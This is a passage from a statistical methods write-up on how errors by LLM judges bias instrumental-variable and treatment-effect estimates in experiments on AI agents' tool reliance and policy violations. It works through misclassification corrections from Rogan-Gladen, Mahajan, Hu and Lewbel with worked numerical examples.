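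The table also includes two judges described earlier, one that treats the line as evidence of reliance and one that bases its score on phrases that the line makes more common. In cells with two numbers, the first is a0.

| Judge | Errors without the line | Errors with the line | Flag rate without | Flag rate with | Measured first stage | Wald estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
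| Same errors in both arms | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.286 |
| Readier to flag with the line | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.755 | 0.445 | 0.18 |
| Reads the line | 0, 0.20 | 0.20, 0 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.154 |
| Goes by phrases | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.182 |
| Misses more with the line | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.05, 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.295 | −0.015 | −5.33 |

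If the judge that reads the line instead ignored it and answered "no" whenever it was in doubt, it would be right less often, and the Wald estimate would be 0.25. That is about as far from 0.20 as 0.154 is. But the evaluator would know that 0.25 is too high and have a formula for the error, whereas they could not tell from the flags that 0.154 is too low.

Errors can also cancel. If the line changed a0 from 0.10 to 0.15 and a1 from 0.20 to 0.05, the measured first stage would be exactly 0.40 and the Wald estimate would be right by accident.

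In the last row of the table, the estimate has the wrong sign. The line raises the miss rate to 0.60, perhaps because the agent now makes so many tool calls that the judge can't tell which ones mattered. As a result, the flag rate falls slightly even though reliance more than doubles. The judge still does better than guessing in both arms, since a0 + a1 is below 1 in each. A change of this size is plausible, because Qwen3-8B's miss rate differed by about as much between kinds of jailbreak attack.

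An effect on a probability cannot be −5.33, so an evaluator would probably notice that something was wrong. With 1,000 runs per arm, the measured first stage of −0.015 would also be smaller in magnitude than its standard error of about 0.02, and the evaluator would likely conclude that the line does not influence reliance at all. Other combinations of error rates are harder to spot. If, among runs without the line, the judge wrongly flagged 40% of the non-relying runs and missed only 5% of the relying ones, the estimate would be −0.30.

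The outcome difference remains trustworthy in all these cases because it doesn't use the judge's scores. If the line is a valid instrument and the evaluator has other reasons to believe that it increases reliance, the evaluator can conclude from the extra 80 violations that reliance raises the violation rate, but not by how much.

The true effect could be recovered if each arm's error rates were known. Jiang and Ding's formula corrects each arm's flag rate before subtracting one from the other. In the 0.18 case, the corrected rate for the arm with the line is (0.755 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.70, which is the true rate of reliance. The correction requires human labels or some other source for all four error rates.

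Some experimental designs make the error rates unequal. Jiang and Ding discuss trials in which the control group has no access to the treatment. The corresponding agent experiment would remove the search tool in one arm. Reliance would then be impossible in that arm, and the evaluator could record it as zero without a judge, so false flags would occur only in the other arm. If 70% of the runs in that other arm involve reliance, the outcome difference is 0.14 and the flag rate is 0.59, so the estimate is 0.14/0.59 = 0.237. Knowing the true reliance rate in one arm reduces the bias but does not remove it.

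### A second judge as the instrument

Researchers who have two noisy measurements of the same thing but no experiment often use one measurement as an instrument for the other. Whether this works depends on the kind of error in the measurements. The method is appealing with LLM judges because a second score is inexpensive.

Suppose that two judges give continuous scores, S1 = S* + e1 and S2 = S* + e2, where S* is the true value. The errors are unrelated to S*, to the outcome and to each other. If S* is exogenous with effect β, then

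Cov(Y, S2) / Cov(S1, S2) = β Var(S*) / Var(S*) = β.

The errors add noise to each score, but they don't contribute to either covariance, and the ratio is right.

Now let the judges give flags T1 and T2 whose errors are independent once the true behaviour is known. Write r1 and r2 for each judge's value of 1 − a0 − a1, and p for the share of runs with the behaviour. For an exogenous behaviour,

Cov(Y, T2) / Cov(T1, T2) = β r2 p(1 − p) / [r1 r2 p(1 − p)] = β / r1.

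The estimate depends on the first judge's quality but not on the second's. In the exogenous version of the example, a simple comparison gives 0.141, and using the second judge changes the estimate to 0.286. A perfect second judge used in the same way would also give 0.286.

The difference between the two cases is one of scale. When S* rises by one unit, S1 also rises by one unit on average. When T* goes from 0 to 1, the chance of a flag rises by only 0.70, so a change of one unit in the flag corresponds to more than one unit of behaviour. Independent errors do nothing about this. There is a second problem when the behaviour is endogenous. The second judge's flag tracks reliance, and through reliance it tracks difficulty, so the confounding stays in the estimate, which would be 0.36 / 0.70 = 0.51 in the original example. (For an exogenous behaviour, other estimators can use a second flag to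 recover the effect.)

In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya (2026) applied this method to continuous LLM scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated, from 0 to 100, how much generative AI could help with each of 18,796 work tasks from a US occupational database, and Claude Sonnet 4 also rated a fifth of them. In a regression of wages on the occupations' scores, the coefficient was 0.080 with Haiku's scores alone and 0.100 with Sonnet's scores as the instrument.

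Espinal Maya takes the increase as direct evidence that the scores contain classical error and that the method corrected it. But an increase alone cannot confirm the new value, because a coefficient also rises when the method overcorrects, as the move from 0.141 to 0.286 shows. Also, on a scale from 0 to 100, a score near either end can be far off in only one direction. This is a milder form of the problem with flags.

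It is also doubtful that the errors are independent. On 114 tasks rated by all three models, Claude Haiku's and Claude Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.77, while the scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had correlations of only 0.41 with Haiku's and 0.31 with Sonnet's. Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family make better instruments. But the higher agreement could equally come from errors that the two Claude models share, which would leave part of the shrinkage uncorrected.

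An earlier paper by Espinal Maya had estimated the regression's second coefficient using an instrument unrelated to any LLM. That instrument gave 0.234, whereas Sonnet's scores gave 0.041. The new paper attributes the higher figure to removing endogeneity, which a second set of scores can't do.

In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, Canen and Enamorado (2026) use a single model to construct the instrument. They randomly split the documents into two halves, match each document in one half to a similar one in the other, and use the model's score for the match as the instrument. When they applied this method to earlier research on speeches in the German parliament, it raised most estimates of how gendered language affects the audience's reactions by 50 to 100%.

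The method assumes that the error in a document's score averages zero. Canen and Enamorado in effect satisfy this by definition, because they define the true value as the model's average score for that document. Their method therefore removes random variation in the scores, but not a systematic difference between the model's average score and the facts. In their simulations, an error shared by all documents removed most of the method's benefit. With a true coefficient of −2 and medium noise, the estimate's typical error was 0.92 with the instrument and 1.01 without it.

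Averaging many flags doesn't make the error classical either. In their other application, a classifier labelled each of more than 418,000 exchanges between investors and Chinese firms as political or not, and an index for each firm summarised the labels. If such an index is the share of exchanges flagged, and the classifier errs at constant rates, the index changes by only 1 − a0 − a1 for each one-unit change in the true share. An instrumental variables estimate would then overstate the effect by the same factor as before.

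### When the flag is the outcome

Suppose the evaluator only wants to know whether the line makes the agent rely on its tools more often. The line is now the cause and the flag is the outcome. A coin toss assigns the line, so no instrument is needed. Judge error now shrinks the estimated effect to 1 − a0 − a1 times the true effect, so the flag rates differ by 0.28 when the true rates differ by 0.40.

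A raw flag rate can be close to the true rate in one arm and far from it in the other. Lee and colleagues show that it is too high when the true rate is below a0 / (a0 + a1), which is one third for this judge, and too low when the true rate is above that. The flag rate is 0.31 without the line, where the true rate is 0.30, and 0.59 with the line, where the true rate is 0.70.

The correction that Lee and colleagues take from disease screening dates from a 1978 article by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. It solves the flag-rate equation for the true rate:

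true rate = (flag rate − a0) / (1 − a0 − a1).

This gives (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.30 and (0.59 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.70. In practice a0 and a1 are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels, and a confidence interval has to allow for that. If f is the flag rate among n judged runs, p is the corrected rate, and people have labelled m0 further runs without the behaviour and m1 with it, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

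[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² a0(1 − a0)/m0 + p² a1(1 − a1)/m1] / (1 − a0 − a1)².

With 1,000 judged runs and 100 labelled runs of each kind, the 95% interval for the arm with the line is about 0.70 ± 0.09. The usual interval around the raw rate is 0.59 ± 0.03, which is a third as wide and excludes the true rate. Judging a million runs would reduce the 0.09 only to 0.08, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels, especially those used to estimate the miss rate. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind, then collecting more of whichever kind adds most to the interval's width.

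When there are few human labels, the estimates of a0 and a1 can be far off, and their errors carry over into the formula's result. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead estimate the true rate and both error rates together, and restrict the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This adds some bias but reduces variance. Mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also let the error rates vary with the judge's confidence.

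Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the behaviour is more or less common among the judged runs than among the labelled ones, as long as the judge's errors depend only on the truth. But the errors can also depend on which model wrote the answer, so a0 and a1 estimated from one model's labelled answers may not apply to other models. Fiedler tested this on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a0 + a1 of about 0.91 for Gemma and 0.62 for Qwen.

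Gemma was 12.7 points behind in the raw verdicts. Correcting them with shared error rates widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the correction also widened the gap, from 11.5 to 21.8 points.

With shared error rates, the a0 in the numerator cancels between the two models, so the correction just divides the raw difference by 1 − a0 − a1. This made matters worse because the division enlarges any part of the difference that comes from the judge along with the real part, and enlarges it most when the judge is poor. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

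On mathematics questions, the judges' error sums differed so little between the two models that the difference could be due to chance. The models' accuracies were only 0.3 points apart, yet the shared correction with Mistral Large put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero. Failing to find a difference in a judge's error rates is therefore weak evidence that using the same rates for both models is safe, especially when the true accuracy gap is small.

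Small differences in error between arms can matter even when the judge is good. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) derives the equation given above for unequal arms in the case of a company that tests a product change by having a judge pass or fail the outputs. In a numerical example, the judge passes 90% of good outputs and fails 95% of bad ones, and the change raises the true pass rate by 2.0 points to 65%. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, the measured effect would be 1.7 points. If the judge recognises good outputs 3 points less often after the change, the measured effect falls by a further 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points, to −0.25. Testing on more tasks would make the evaluator more certain of the wrong sign.

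### One judge for both questions

Suppose now that a judge decides both whether the agent relied on the tool and whether it broke the policy. Let b0 and b1 be the false-positive and false-negative rates for violations. If each verdict's errors depend only on the true answer to its own question, Jiang and Ding's result is

Wald estimate = true effect × (1 − b0 − b1) / (1 − a0 − a1).

If the judge were equally good at both questions, the estimate would be correct, because the shrinkage from one set of errors would offset the inflation from the other.

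A judge that reads one transcript to decide both whether the agent relied on the tool and whether the run contains a violation is unlikely to make independent errors on the two questions. Schultzberg notes that errors may be correlated in this way when a judge scores the same live sessions that supply the outcome. Suppose that reliance has no effect, that it occurs in half of all runs, and that 40% of runs contain a violation with or without it. Suppose also that in a random tenth of runs the judge forms a bad impression of the transcript and answers "yes" to both questions, and that it is right in all other runs. Among runs without reliance, every run wrongly flagged for reliance then has a recorded violation, compared with 40% of the rest, so the assumption of non-differential error fails. A simple comparison of flagged with unflagged runs would show an effect of 0.11, although the true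 effect is zero.

This fault would not change the Wald estimate, because the bad impressions are equally common in both arms and shrink its numerator and denominator by the same factor. The estimate would be wrong if the judge's answer to one question influenced its answer to the other. In the running example, suppose the judge identifies reliance perfectly but also reports a violation in 10% of the clean runs in which the agent relied on the tool. There are 110 such runs without the line and 310 with it, so the judge adds 11 false violations to one arm and 31 to the other. The outcome difference rises from 0.08 to 0.10 and the estimate from 0.20 to 0.25. The extra 0.05 comes entirely from the effect of tool reliance on the judge's error rate.

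Violations can also affect how the judge scores reliance, even if a program records them, as long as the judge can see them in the transcript. A judge might miss reliance in 10% of the relying runs that contain a violation and in 30% of those that don't. Violations occur in 63% of the relying runs without the line and 56% of those with it, because a smaller share of the runs with it are on hard tasks. The miss rate would then be 0.17 without the line and 0.19 with it, even though the judge never saw the line and treated identical transcripts alike.

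## Mahajan's and Hu's results for an exogenous behaviour

The corrections so far all needed the judge's error rates, which the evaluator had to estimate from human labels. If the behaviour is exogenous, the evaluator can estimate them from the experiment's data instead. Mahajan (2006), in *Identification and Estimation of Regression Models with Misclassification*, proved that the flags, the outcomes and one further variable, such as the prompt line, determine both error rates and the effect. Hu (2008), in *Identification and estimation of nonlinear models with misclassification error using instrumental variables*, gave a general solution for behaviours with more than two categories and a direct way to calculate the answer.

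Take again the exogenous version of the running example, with violation rates of 0.50 in relying runs and 0.30 in the others, and the judge with a0 = 0.10 and a1 = 0.20 in both arms. The line still raises reliance from 30% to 70%. With 1,000 runs per arm, the evaluator sees only these counts:

| Arm | Flagged? | Runs | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | No | 690 | 219 | 0.317 |
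| Without the line | Yes | 310 | 141 | 0.455 |
| With the line | No | 410 | 151 | 0.368 |
| With the line | Yes | 590 | 289 | 0.490 |

### What Mahajan's theorem assumes

DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno restate the theorem with five premises. The most demanding is

E[Y | T*, T, Z] = E[Y | T*].

Among runs with the same true behaviour, the average outcome must not depend on the judge's flag or on the arm. The condition on the flag is called non-differential error. Chen, Hu and Lewbel (2007), in *Nonparametric Identification of Regression Models Containing a Misclassified Dichotomous Regressor without Instruments*, warn that this condition is doubtful when the person who supplies the report also helps determine the outcome. Kasahara and Shimotsu give the example of people who earn more because they lie about having finished college. A judge that relies on the agent's own account of its tool use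 may have the same problem, because the agent also produces the violations.

The part about the arm is stronger than the usual conditions, and it can fail even when the instrument is valid and the behaviour is exogenous. Suppose that without the line the violation rate is 0.27 in non-relying runs and 0.57 in relying ones, and that with the line the rates are 0.37 and 0.47. Averaged over both arms, the rates are 0.30 and 0.50, and with a perfect judge the simple comparison and the Wald estimate would both be 0.20. But reliance adds 0.30 in one arm and 0.10 in the other, so the violation rate depends on the arm even when the behaviour is known. DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno found that Harley Frazis and Mark Loewenstein stated only the weaker conditions in a 2003 proof but used the stronger one without saying so.

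The line must also change how often the agent relies on the tool:

P(T* = 1 | Z = 0) ≠ P(T* = 1 | Z = 1).

If it did not, the arms would have the same flag and violation rates, and the second arm would only add more runs of the same kind.

Another assumption is that a0 and a1 are the same in both arms. *Correcting for Misclassified Binary Regressors Using Instrumental Variables* shows that this assumption is invalid in routine empirical settings. Mahajan does let the error rates vary with other observed variables. For instance, a judge may miss more reliance in billing requests than in delivery requests, provided that the evaluator knows each request's type and analyses each type separately. Within a type, the rates must still be the same in both arms.

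The judge must also do better than chance (a0 + a1 < 1). If the sum were above 1, the method would still find the correct two violation rates, but it would swap them between the groups and reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

Finally, the average outcome must differ between runs with and without the behaviour. If 40% of runs ended in a violation whether or not the agent relied on the tool, violations would not help identify the runs in which it did. The evaluator would still find an effect of zero, since the arms would have equal violation rates, but could not work out how often the judge errs.

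Given these premises, Mahajan's theorem identifies a0, a1 and the average outcome with and without the behaviour. The difference between those averages is the causal effect only if the behaviour is exogenous.

### Counting equations, and why the count proves little

Every run falls into one of four cells, according to whether it has a flag and whether it has a violation. The shares of the four cells add up to 1, so each arm supplies three independent numbers and the experiment supplies six. There are also six unknowns: the reliance rate in each arm, the judge's two error rates, and the violation rate with and without reliance. (DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno count four equations and four unknowns, because they first use the flag rates to eliminate the reliance rates.)

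Hu objects to treating such a count as proof, because the unknowns multiply each other, and a nonlinear system with as many equations as unknowns can have several solutions or none. This system has two, one of which is the set of values used to build the table. In the other, the agent relies on the tool in 70% of runs without the line and 30% with it, the violation rate is 0.50 without reliance and 0.30 with it, and the judge has a0 = 0.80 and a1 = 0.90. Both solutions produce exactly the counts in the table, and only the premise that a0 + a1 is below 1 excludes the second.

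### Separating the two kinds of run

Each arm is a mixture of relying and non-relying runs. The violation rate is 50% among relying runs and 30% among non-relying runs, whether or not the judge flagged them. In a mixture, flagged runs have a higher violation rate because a larger share of them are relying runs. The evaluator can therefore try subtracting different multiples of one arm from the other until the flagged and unflagged runs have the same violation rate, which means only one kind of run is left.

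Multiplying the counts with the line by seven and subtracting three times the counts without it does this. Swapping the two arms in that calculation does it too.

| Combination | Unflagged runs | Violations among them | Flagged runs | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × with the line − 3 × without | 800 | 400 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| 7 × without the line − 3 × with | 3,600 | 1,080 | 400 | 120 |

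In the upper row, the violation rate is 50% in both columns, and the judge failed to flag 800 of 4,000 runs, so a1 = 0.20. In the lower row, the violation rate is 30% in both columns, and the judge flagged 400 of 4,000 runs, so a0 = 0.10. The evaluator can find the weights without knowing the reliance rates, because requiring equal violation rates gives a quadratic equation whose two solutions are the ratios 7:3 and 3:7.

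### Hu's matrix argument

Hu's method does the same thing with matrices, which makes it easy to extend. Let F be the matrix whose columns give the shares of unflagged and flagged runs in each arm, (0.69, 0.31) without the line and (0.41, 0.59) with it. Let G be the matrix whose columns give the shares of all runs in each arm that are unflagged with a violation and flagged with a violation, (0.219, 0.141) without the line and (0.151, 0.289) with it. The evaluator can observe both matrices.

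Three further tables are unknown. E holds the judge's labelling probabilities, with columns (1 − a0, a0) for non-relying runs and (a1, 1 − a1) for relying ones. R holds the shares of non-relying and relying runs in each arm. D has the two violation rates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

A flag can come from a relying or a non-relying run, so each entry of F is a sum over the two possible truths. Matrix multiplication performs this kind of sum:

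F = E R.

For G, each term in the sum also contains the violation rate for that truth:

G = E D R.

This step needs the premises. If the violation rate depended on the flag or the arm as well as on the truth, D alone could not go between the other two tables, and if the error rates differed between arms, a single E could not describe them.

Multiplying G by the inverse of F removes R:

G F⁻¹ = E D R R⁻¹ E⁻¹ = E D E⁻¹.

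The left side contains only observed numbers, and the right side is an eigenvalue decomposition. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvalues of G F⁻¹ are therefore the two violation rates, and its eigenvectors are the columns of E, which contain the judge's error rates.

In the example, G F⁻¹ has columns (0.294, −0.023) and (0.051, 0.506), to three decimals. Its diagonal entries add up to 0.80 and its determinant is 0.042 / 0.28 = 0.15, so the eigenvalues solve

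λ² − 0.80 λ + 0.15 = 0,

which gives 0.30 and 0.50. The eigenvector for 0.30 is proportional to (9, 1). Any multiple of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector, but the entries here are shares and must add up to 1, so this one is (0.9, 0.1) and a0 is 0.10. The eigenvector for 0.50 is proportional to (1, 4), or (0.2, 0.8) after scaling, so a1 is 0.20. The effect is 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. Multiplying F by the inverse of E then recovers the reliance rates, 0.30 and 0.70.

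The outcome doesn't have to be yes or no. In the lecture slides *Microeconomic Models with Latent Variables* (Hu, 2016), each entry of G becomes the share of runs in a cell multiplied by their average outcome. The eigenvalues are then average outcomes, for example the average cost of a run with and without reliance.

### What the calculation gives when a premise fails

Suppose violations are visible to the judge in the transcript. It misses reliance in 16% of relying runs that contain a violation and in 24% of those that do not. Half of the relying runs in each arm contain a violation, so a1 is still 0.20 in both arms, but the error is now differential.

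We can also apply the calculation to two earlier cases. In one, the judge flags more readily when the line is present, with error rates of 0.10 and 0.20 without the line and 0.30 and 0.05 with it. In the other, reliance adds 0.30 to the violation rate without the line and 0.10 with it.

| Case | a0 found | a1 found | Effect found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All premises hold | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Judge misses less when there is a violation | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.229 |
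| Judge flags more readily with the line | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.164 |
| Reliance matters more without the line | −0.13 | 0.34 | 0.226 |

In the last case, the estimated error rate is negative, which is impossible, so the evaluator would know that something was wrong. The other two faults produce believable numbers. The judge whose errors depend on the line would appear very accurate, although it wrongly flags 30% of the non-relying runs in one arm. All six equations are needed to solve for the six unknowns, so none is left to check the answer, and more runs would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

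### Matching the answers to the categories

An eigenvalue decomposition gives eigenvalue-eigenvector pairs in no particular order. It shows that one kind of run has a violation rate of 0.30 and that the judge flags 10% of such runs, but not that these are the runs without reliance. To identify them, the evaluator needs a further assumption, based on other knowledge, which Hu calls an ordering condition. For a yes/no behaviour, a0 + a1 < 1 is enough, because it means the judge flags relying runs more often than the others.

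For more categories, Hu proposes two kinds of condition. One is that people are more likely to give the true answer than any other. The slides illustrate this with a study of American students by Thomas Kane, Cecilia Rouse and Douglas Staiger (1999). Among people who had some college but no degree, 11.1% reported no college, 77.2% some college and 11.7% a degree. If a decomposition produced the eigenvector (0.111, 0.772, 0.117), we could tell that it belonged to the people with some college because its second entry is the largest.

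LLM judges do not always meet this condition. The small graders in Bin Safi's study labelled most compliant answers as evasion. For such a grader, the largest entry in the eigenvector for compliance would be the one for evasion, so two eigenvectors would appear to belong to evasion. For a yes/no behaviour, the condition is stricter than necessary, because it is enough for a0 + a1 to be below 1. Qwen2.5-7B met that weaker requirement in Gao's test, although its most likely verdict on a compliant answer was wrong.

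Hu's alternative is to order the categories by their outcomes, for example by assuming that violations become more common as reliance increases. This puts almost no restriction on the judge's errors, but the evaluator must know the direction of the effect in advance, which may be part of what they ran the experiment to find out.

The matrix argument does not change with the number of categories. Suppose that an agent can ignore the tool's output, use it in part or depend on it entirely. E, D and R then have three rows and three columns. The judge needs three verdicts and the evaluator needs three versions of the prompt, because F has an inverse only if it is square and no column is a weighted sum of the others. Adding or removing a single line gives only two versions. The violation rate must also differ between all three categories, since two equal eigenvalues would leave their eigenvectors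 undetermined. With a yes/no outcome, there are now fifteen equations and fifteen unknowns, and using the decomposition is easier than solving them directly.

### Three views of one hidden fact

The outcome, the flag and the arm are mathematically interchangeable, although they seem to have different roles in the table of counts. Each is related to the true behaviour, and among runs with the same true behaviour, none of them helps to predict the others. Hu's slides describe them as three measurements of one hidden variable and point out that it doesn't matter which counts as the outcome, the measurement or the instrument.

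Even the coin toss is a measurement in this sense. With arms of equal size, the line is present in 70% of the runs that relied and 30% of those that didn't, so guessing "relied" whenever it is present gives false-positive and false-negative rates of 0.30. Guessing "relied" whenever a run ends in a violation gives a false-positive rate of 0.30 and a false-negative rate of 0.50. The method combines these two crude guesses with the language model's judgment and works out the error rates of all three.

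Other variables can take the place of the prompt line. Before Mahajan, two groups of economists had used a second report of the same treatment, and DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno describe his theorem as an extension of those earlier results in which an instrument replaces one of the reports. *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* (2018) allows a covariate, an instrument or a repeated measure. Further judges could supply the repeated measures. Hu's slides describe a study of unemployment in which Shuaizhang Feng and Hu used people's answers about their employment status from three different months. They assumed that the three answers were independent given the person's true status in the current month.

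Two views, the flags and the outcomes, are usually not enough to determine the effect exactly. An evaluator who knows that reliance is exogenous can conclude only that the effect is at least as large as the raw gap, which is 0.141 in the example. Chen and colleagues do not need a third view because they assume that the unexplained part of the outcome has a third moment of zero, as it would if it were symmetric around its average. For a yes/no outcome that occurs at rate q, the third moment is q(1 − q)(1 − 2q), which is zero only if q is 0, 0.5 or 1. Of the violation rates 0.30 and 0.50, only 0.50 satisfies the assumption. The method is better suited to a continuous outcome such as the cost of a run.

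The hidden variable can also be the confounder. *Identification of Causal Models with Unobservables* (Hu, 2021) proposes measuring an unobserved characteristic twice with survey questions. For agents, this would mean two imperfect ratings of each task's difficulty, both made before the outcome is known and with unrelated errors. Among runs with the same behaviour, the two ratings and the outcome are then three indicators of difficulty. The decomposition gives the violation rate at each level of difficulty, and comparing these rates with and without the behaviour gives the effect. This approach needs an exact record of the behaviour, so it would suit logged tool calls but not reliance scored by a judge.

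The three views must have unrelated errors, though recent work has begun to relax this requirement for other kinds of data. *Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models* (Hu, 2025) allows correlated errors in the measurements of several continuous hidden variables, a setting that excludes a judge's yes/no flag. It replaces the two tables with a three-dimensional array of moments and uses Joseph Kruskal's theorem on when such an array has only one decomposition.

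### Lewbel's three-valued variable

An evaluator may doubt that the prompt line affects violations only through reliance. *Estimation of Average Treatment Effects with Misclassification* (Lewbel, 2007) does not require this. The variable that plays the prompt line's role may affect the outcome directly, but it must not change the effect of the behaviour, and it must take at least three values. The behaviour must still be exogenous within each arm.

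DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno explain why three arms are needed by counting equations and unknowns. Each arm contributes two equations. The unknowns are the effect, the two error rates and a baseline violation rate for each arm. Two arms give four equations in five unknowns, and three arms give six equations in six unknowns.

Suppose that the evaluator compares no line, a mild line and a strong one, with reliance rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Either line may cause extra violations by making the agent send more queries, as long as reliance adds 0.20 in every arm. Within an arm, the baseline is the same for all runs, so it does not affect the covariance between flags and violations. If f is the arm's flag rate, this covariance is

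Cov(T, Y) = β (f − a0)(1 − a1 − f) / (1 − a0 − a1).

The covariance is a quadratic function of f, so three points determine it. The three arms have flag rates of 0.31, 0.45 and 0.59 and covariances of 0.0294, 0.0350 and 0.0294. The parabola through these points is 0.286(f − 0.10)(0.80 − f). It crosses zero at a0 = 0.10, the flag rate if the agent never relied on the tool, and at 1 − a1 = 0.80, the flag rate if it always did. Multiplying 0.286 by 0.80 − 0.10 gives the effect, 0.20.

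This approach loses a lot of precision. The solution depends on the parabola's curvature, and in this example the middle covariance is only 0.0056 above the other two. With 1,000 runs per arm, that difference has a standard error of about 0.009. The evaluator would need more than 20,000 runs per arm to reduce the standard error to a third of the difference.

### Estimation and small effects

With real data, the evaluator replaces the probabilities in F and G with the observed shares and does the same calculation. Mahajan's estimator extends this to continuous covariates by averaging over runs with similar values. In the slides, Hu recommends the direct calculation because it needs no search for a best fit, but warns that it can give probabilities below 0 or above 1 in small samples. The evaluator can instead search for the E and D that come closest to satisfying the matrix equation, while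 requiring that all probabilities lie between 0 and 1, each column of E adds up to 1, and the ordering condition holds.

In the two-arm example with 1,000 runs per arm, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.035, compared with 0.021 for the simple comparison with a perfect judge. The estimates of the judge's error rates are less precise, with standard errors of about 0.08 each, and roughly one experiment in nine would produce a negative estimate of a0. A hundred human labels of each kind would give standard errors of 0.03 for a0 and 0.04 for a1. So even when all of Mahajan's premises hold, a modest amount of labelling gives more precise estimates of the judge's error rates than 2,000 unlabelled runs do.

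The estimates get much less precise as the effect gets smaller, because the method distinguishes relying from non-relying runs only by their violation rates. The standard errors of a0 and a1 grow roughly in inverse proportion to the difference between those rates. If reliance raised the violation rate from 0.30 to 0.32 instead of to 0.50, the standard error of a0 would be about 0.75, which is useless for a number between 0 and 1. Random variation could also leave the quadratic equation with no real solution.

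Econometricians call this weak identification. The unknowns have a unique solution in an infinitely large sample, but in a sample of realistic size, the usual confidence intervals can be badly wrong. DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno, in *Mis-classified, Binary, Endogenous Regressors*, show that the problem affects models with an exogenous behaviour as well as their own. Their remedy adds inequalities that stay informative however small the effect is, such as the limits that the flag rates place on a0 and a1. An evaluator who hopes to show that a behaviour is nearly harmless can still use the outcome difference to test for an effect, but should not expect to learn from the experiment how often the judge errs.

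### Mahajan's test for misclassification

Mahajan also proposed a test of whether the judge makes any errors, which checks whether the arm helps to predict the outcome among runs with the same flag. If the judge made no errors, all flagged runs would be relying runs, and their violation rate would be the same in both arms. In the example, the rate among flagged runs is 45.5% without the line and 49.0% with it, because relying runs make up 77% of flagged runs without the line and 95% with it. Among unflagged runs, the rates are 31.7% and 36.8%, because the relying runs that the judge missed are a larger share of them when the line is present.

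With 1,000 runs per arm, a test at the 5% level would detect this judge's errors only about two times in five, even though the judge misses a fifth of the relying runs. Finding no misclassification is therefore weak evidence that the judge is accurate. When the effect is zero, the test cannot detect any errors.

The test also depends on the behaviour being exogenous. In the original running example, hidden difficulty makes the violation rate among relying runs 63% without the line and 56% with it. A perfect judge would flag exactly the relying runs, and the test would wrongly indicate that the gap came from judge errors. Mahajan nevertheless claimed that his theorem could be extended to an endogenous behaviour.

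## Why one instrument cannot correct both confounding and judge error

If Mahajan's claim were right, the evaluator in the running example could recover the effect from the coin toss and the judge's flags, without human labels or a record of task difficulty. The proof is in an appendix to the 2006 article. In 2015, when it was still the only formal solution for a behaviour that is both misclassified and endogenous, DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno found that its assumptions contradict each other.

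### The argument and the contradiction

Mahajan's first step is correct. If the line is a valid instrument and the judge's error rates, a0 and a1, are known and the same in both arms, multiplying the Wald estimate by 1 − a0 − a1 gives the effect, even when the behaviour is endogenous.

The second step takes a0 and a1 from the theorem for an exogenous behaviour. There is a case for this, because the error rates describe only the judge and so don't depend on what produces the relation between reliance and violations. The theorem's condition isn't causal either. It requires that runs with the same true behaviour have the same average outcome, whatever their flag and arm. If it held, the theorem would give the correct error rates and the violation rates of relying and non-relying runs, though those violation rates would still include the confounding.

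To connect the two steps, Mahajan adds an assumption about ε, the part of the outcome that reliance does not explain:

E[ε | T*, T, Z] = E[ε | T*].

The assumption allows the behaviour to be endogenous. In the example, ε averages +0.08 over all relying runs and −0.08 over all the others. The assumption requires these averages to be the same in both arms, but they need not be zero.

DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno show that they cannot be. Let m1 and m0 be the averages of ε among relying and non-relying runs, and let p0 and p1 be the true reliance rates without and with the line. Because the line is a valid instrument, ε averages zero in each arm. Each arm's average is also a weighted average of m0 and m1, so

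(1 − p0) m0 + p0 m1 = 0

(1 − p1) m0 + p1 m1 = 0.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

(p1 − p0)(m1 − m0) = 0.

One of the two factors must be zero. If p1 = p0, the line does not change how often the agent relies on the tool, so there is no first stage. If m1 = m0, the equations above imply that m1 and m0 are both zero, so the behaviour is exogenous. Mahajan's theorem requires a first stage, which rules out the first case. The extension therefore works only for an exogenous behaviour, which the theorem already covered. For an endogenous behaviour, the algebra in Mahajan's appendix divides by zero.

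The running example has a first stage and an endogenous behaviour, so the averages of ε have to differ between the arms:

| Arm | Share of runs with reliance | Average ε, relying runs | Average ε, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 0.30 | 0.133 | −0.057 |
| With the line | 0.70 | 0.057 | −0.133 |

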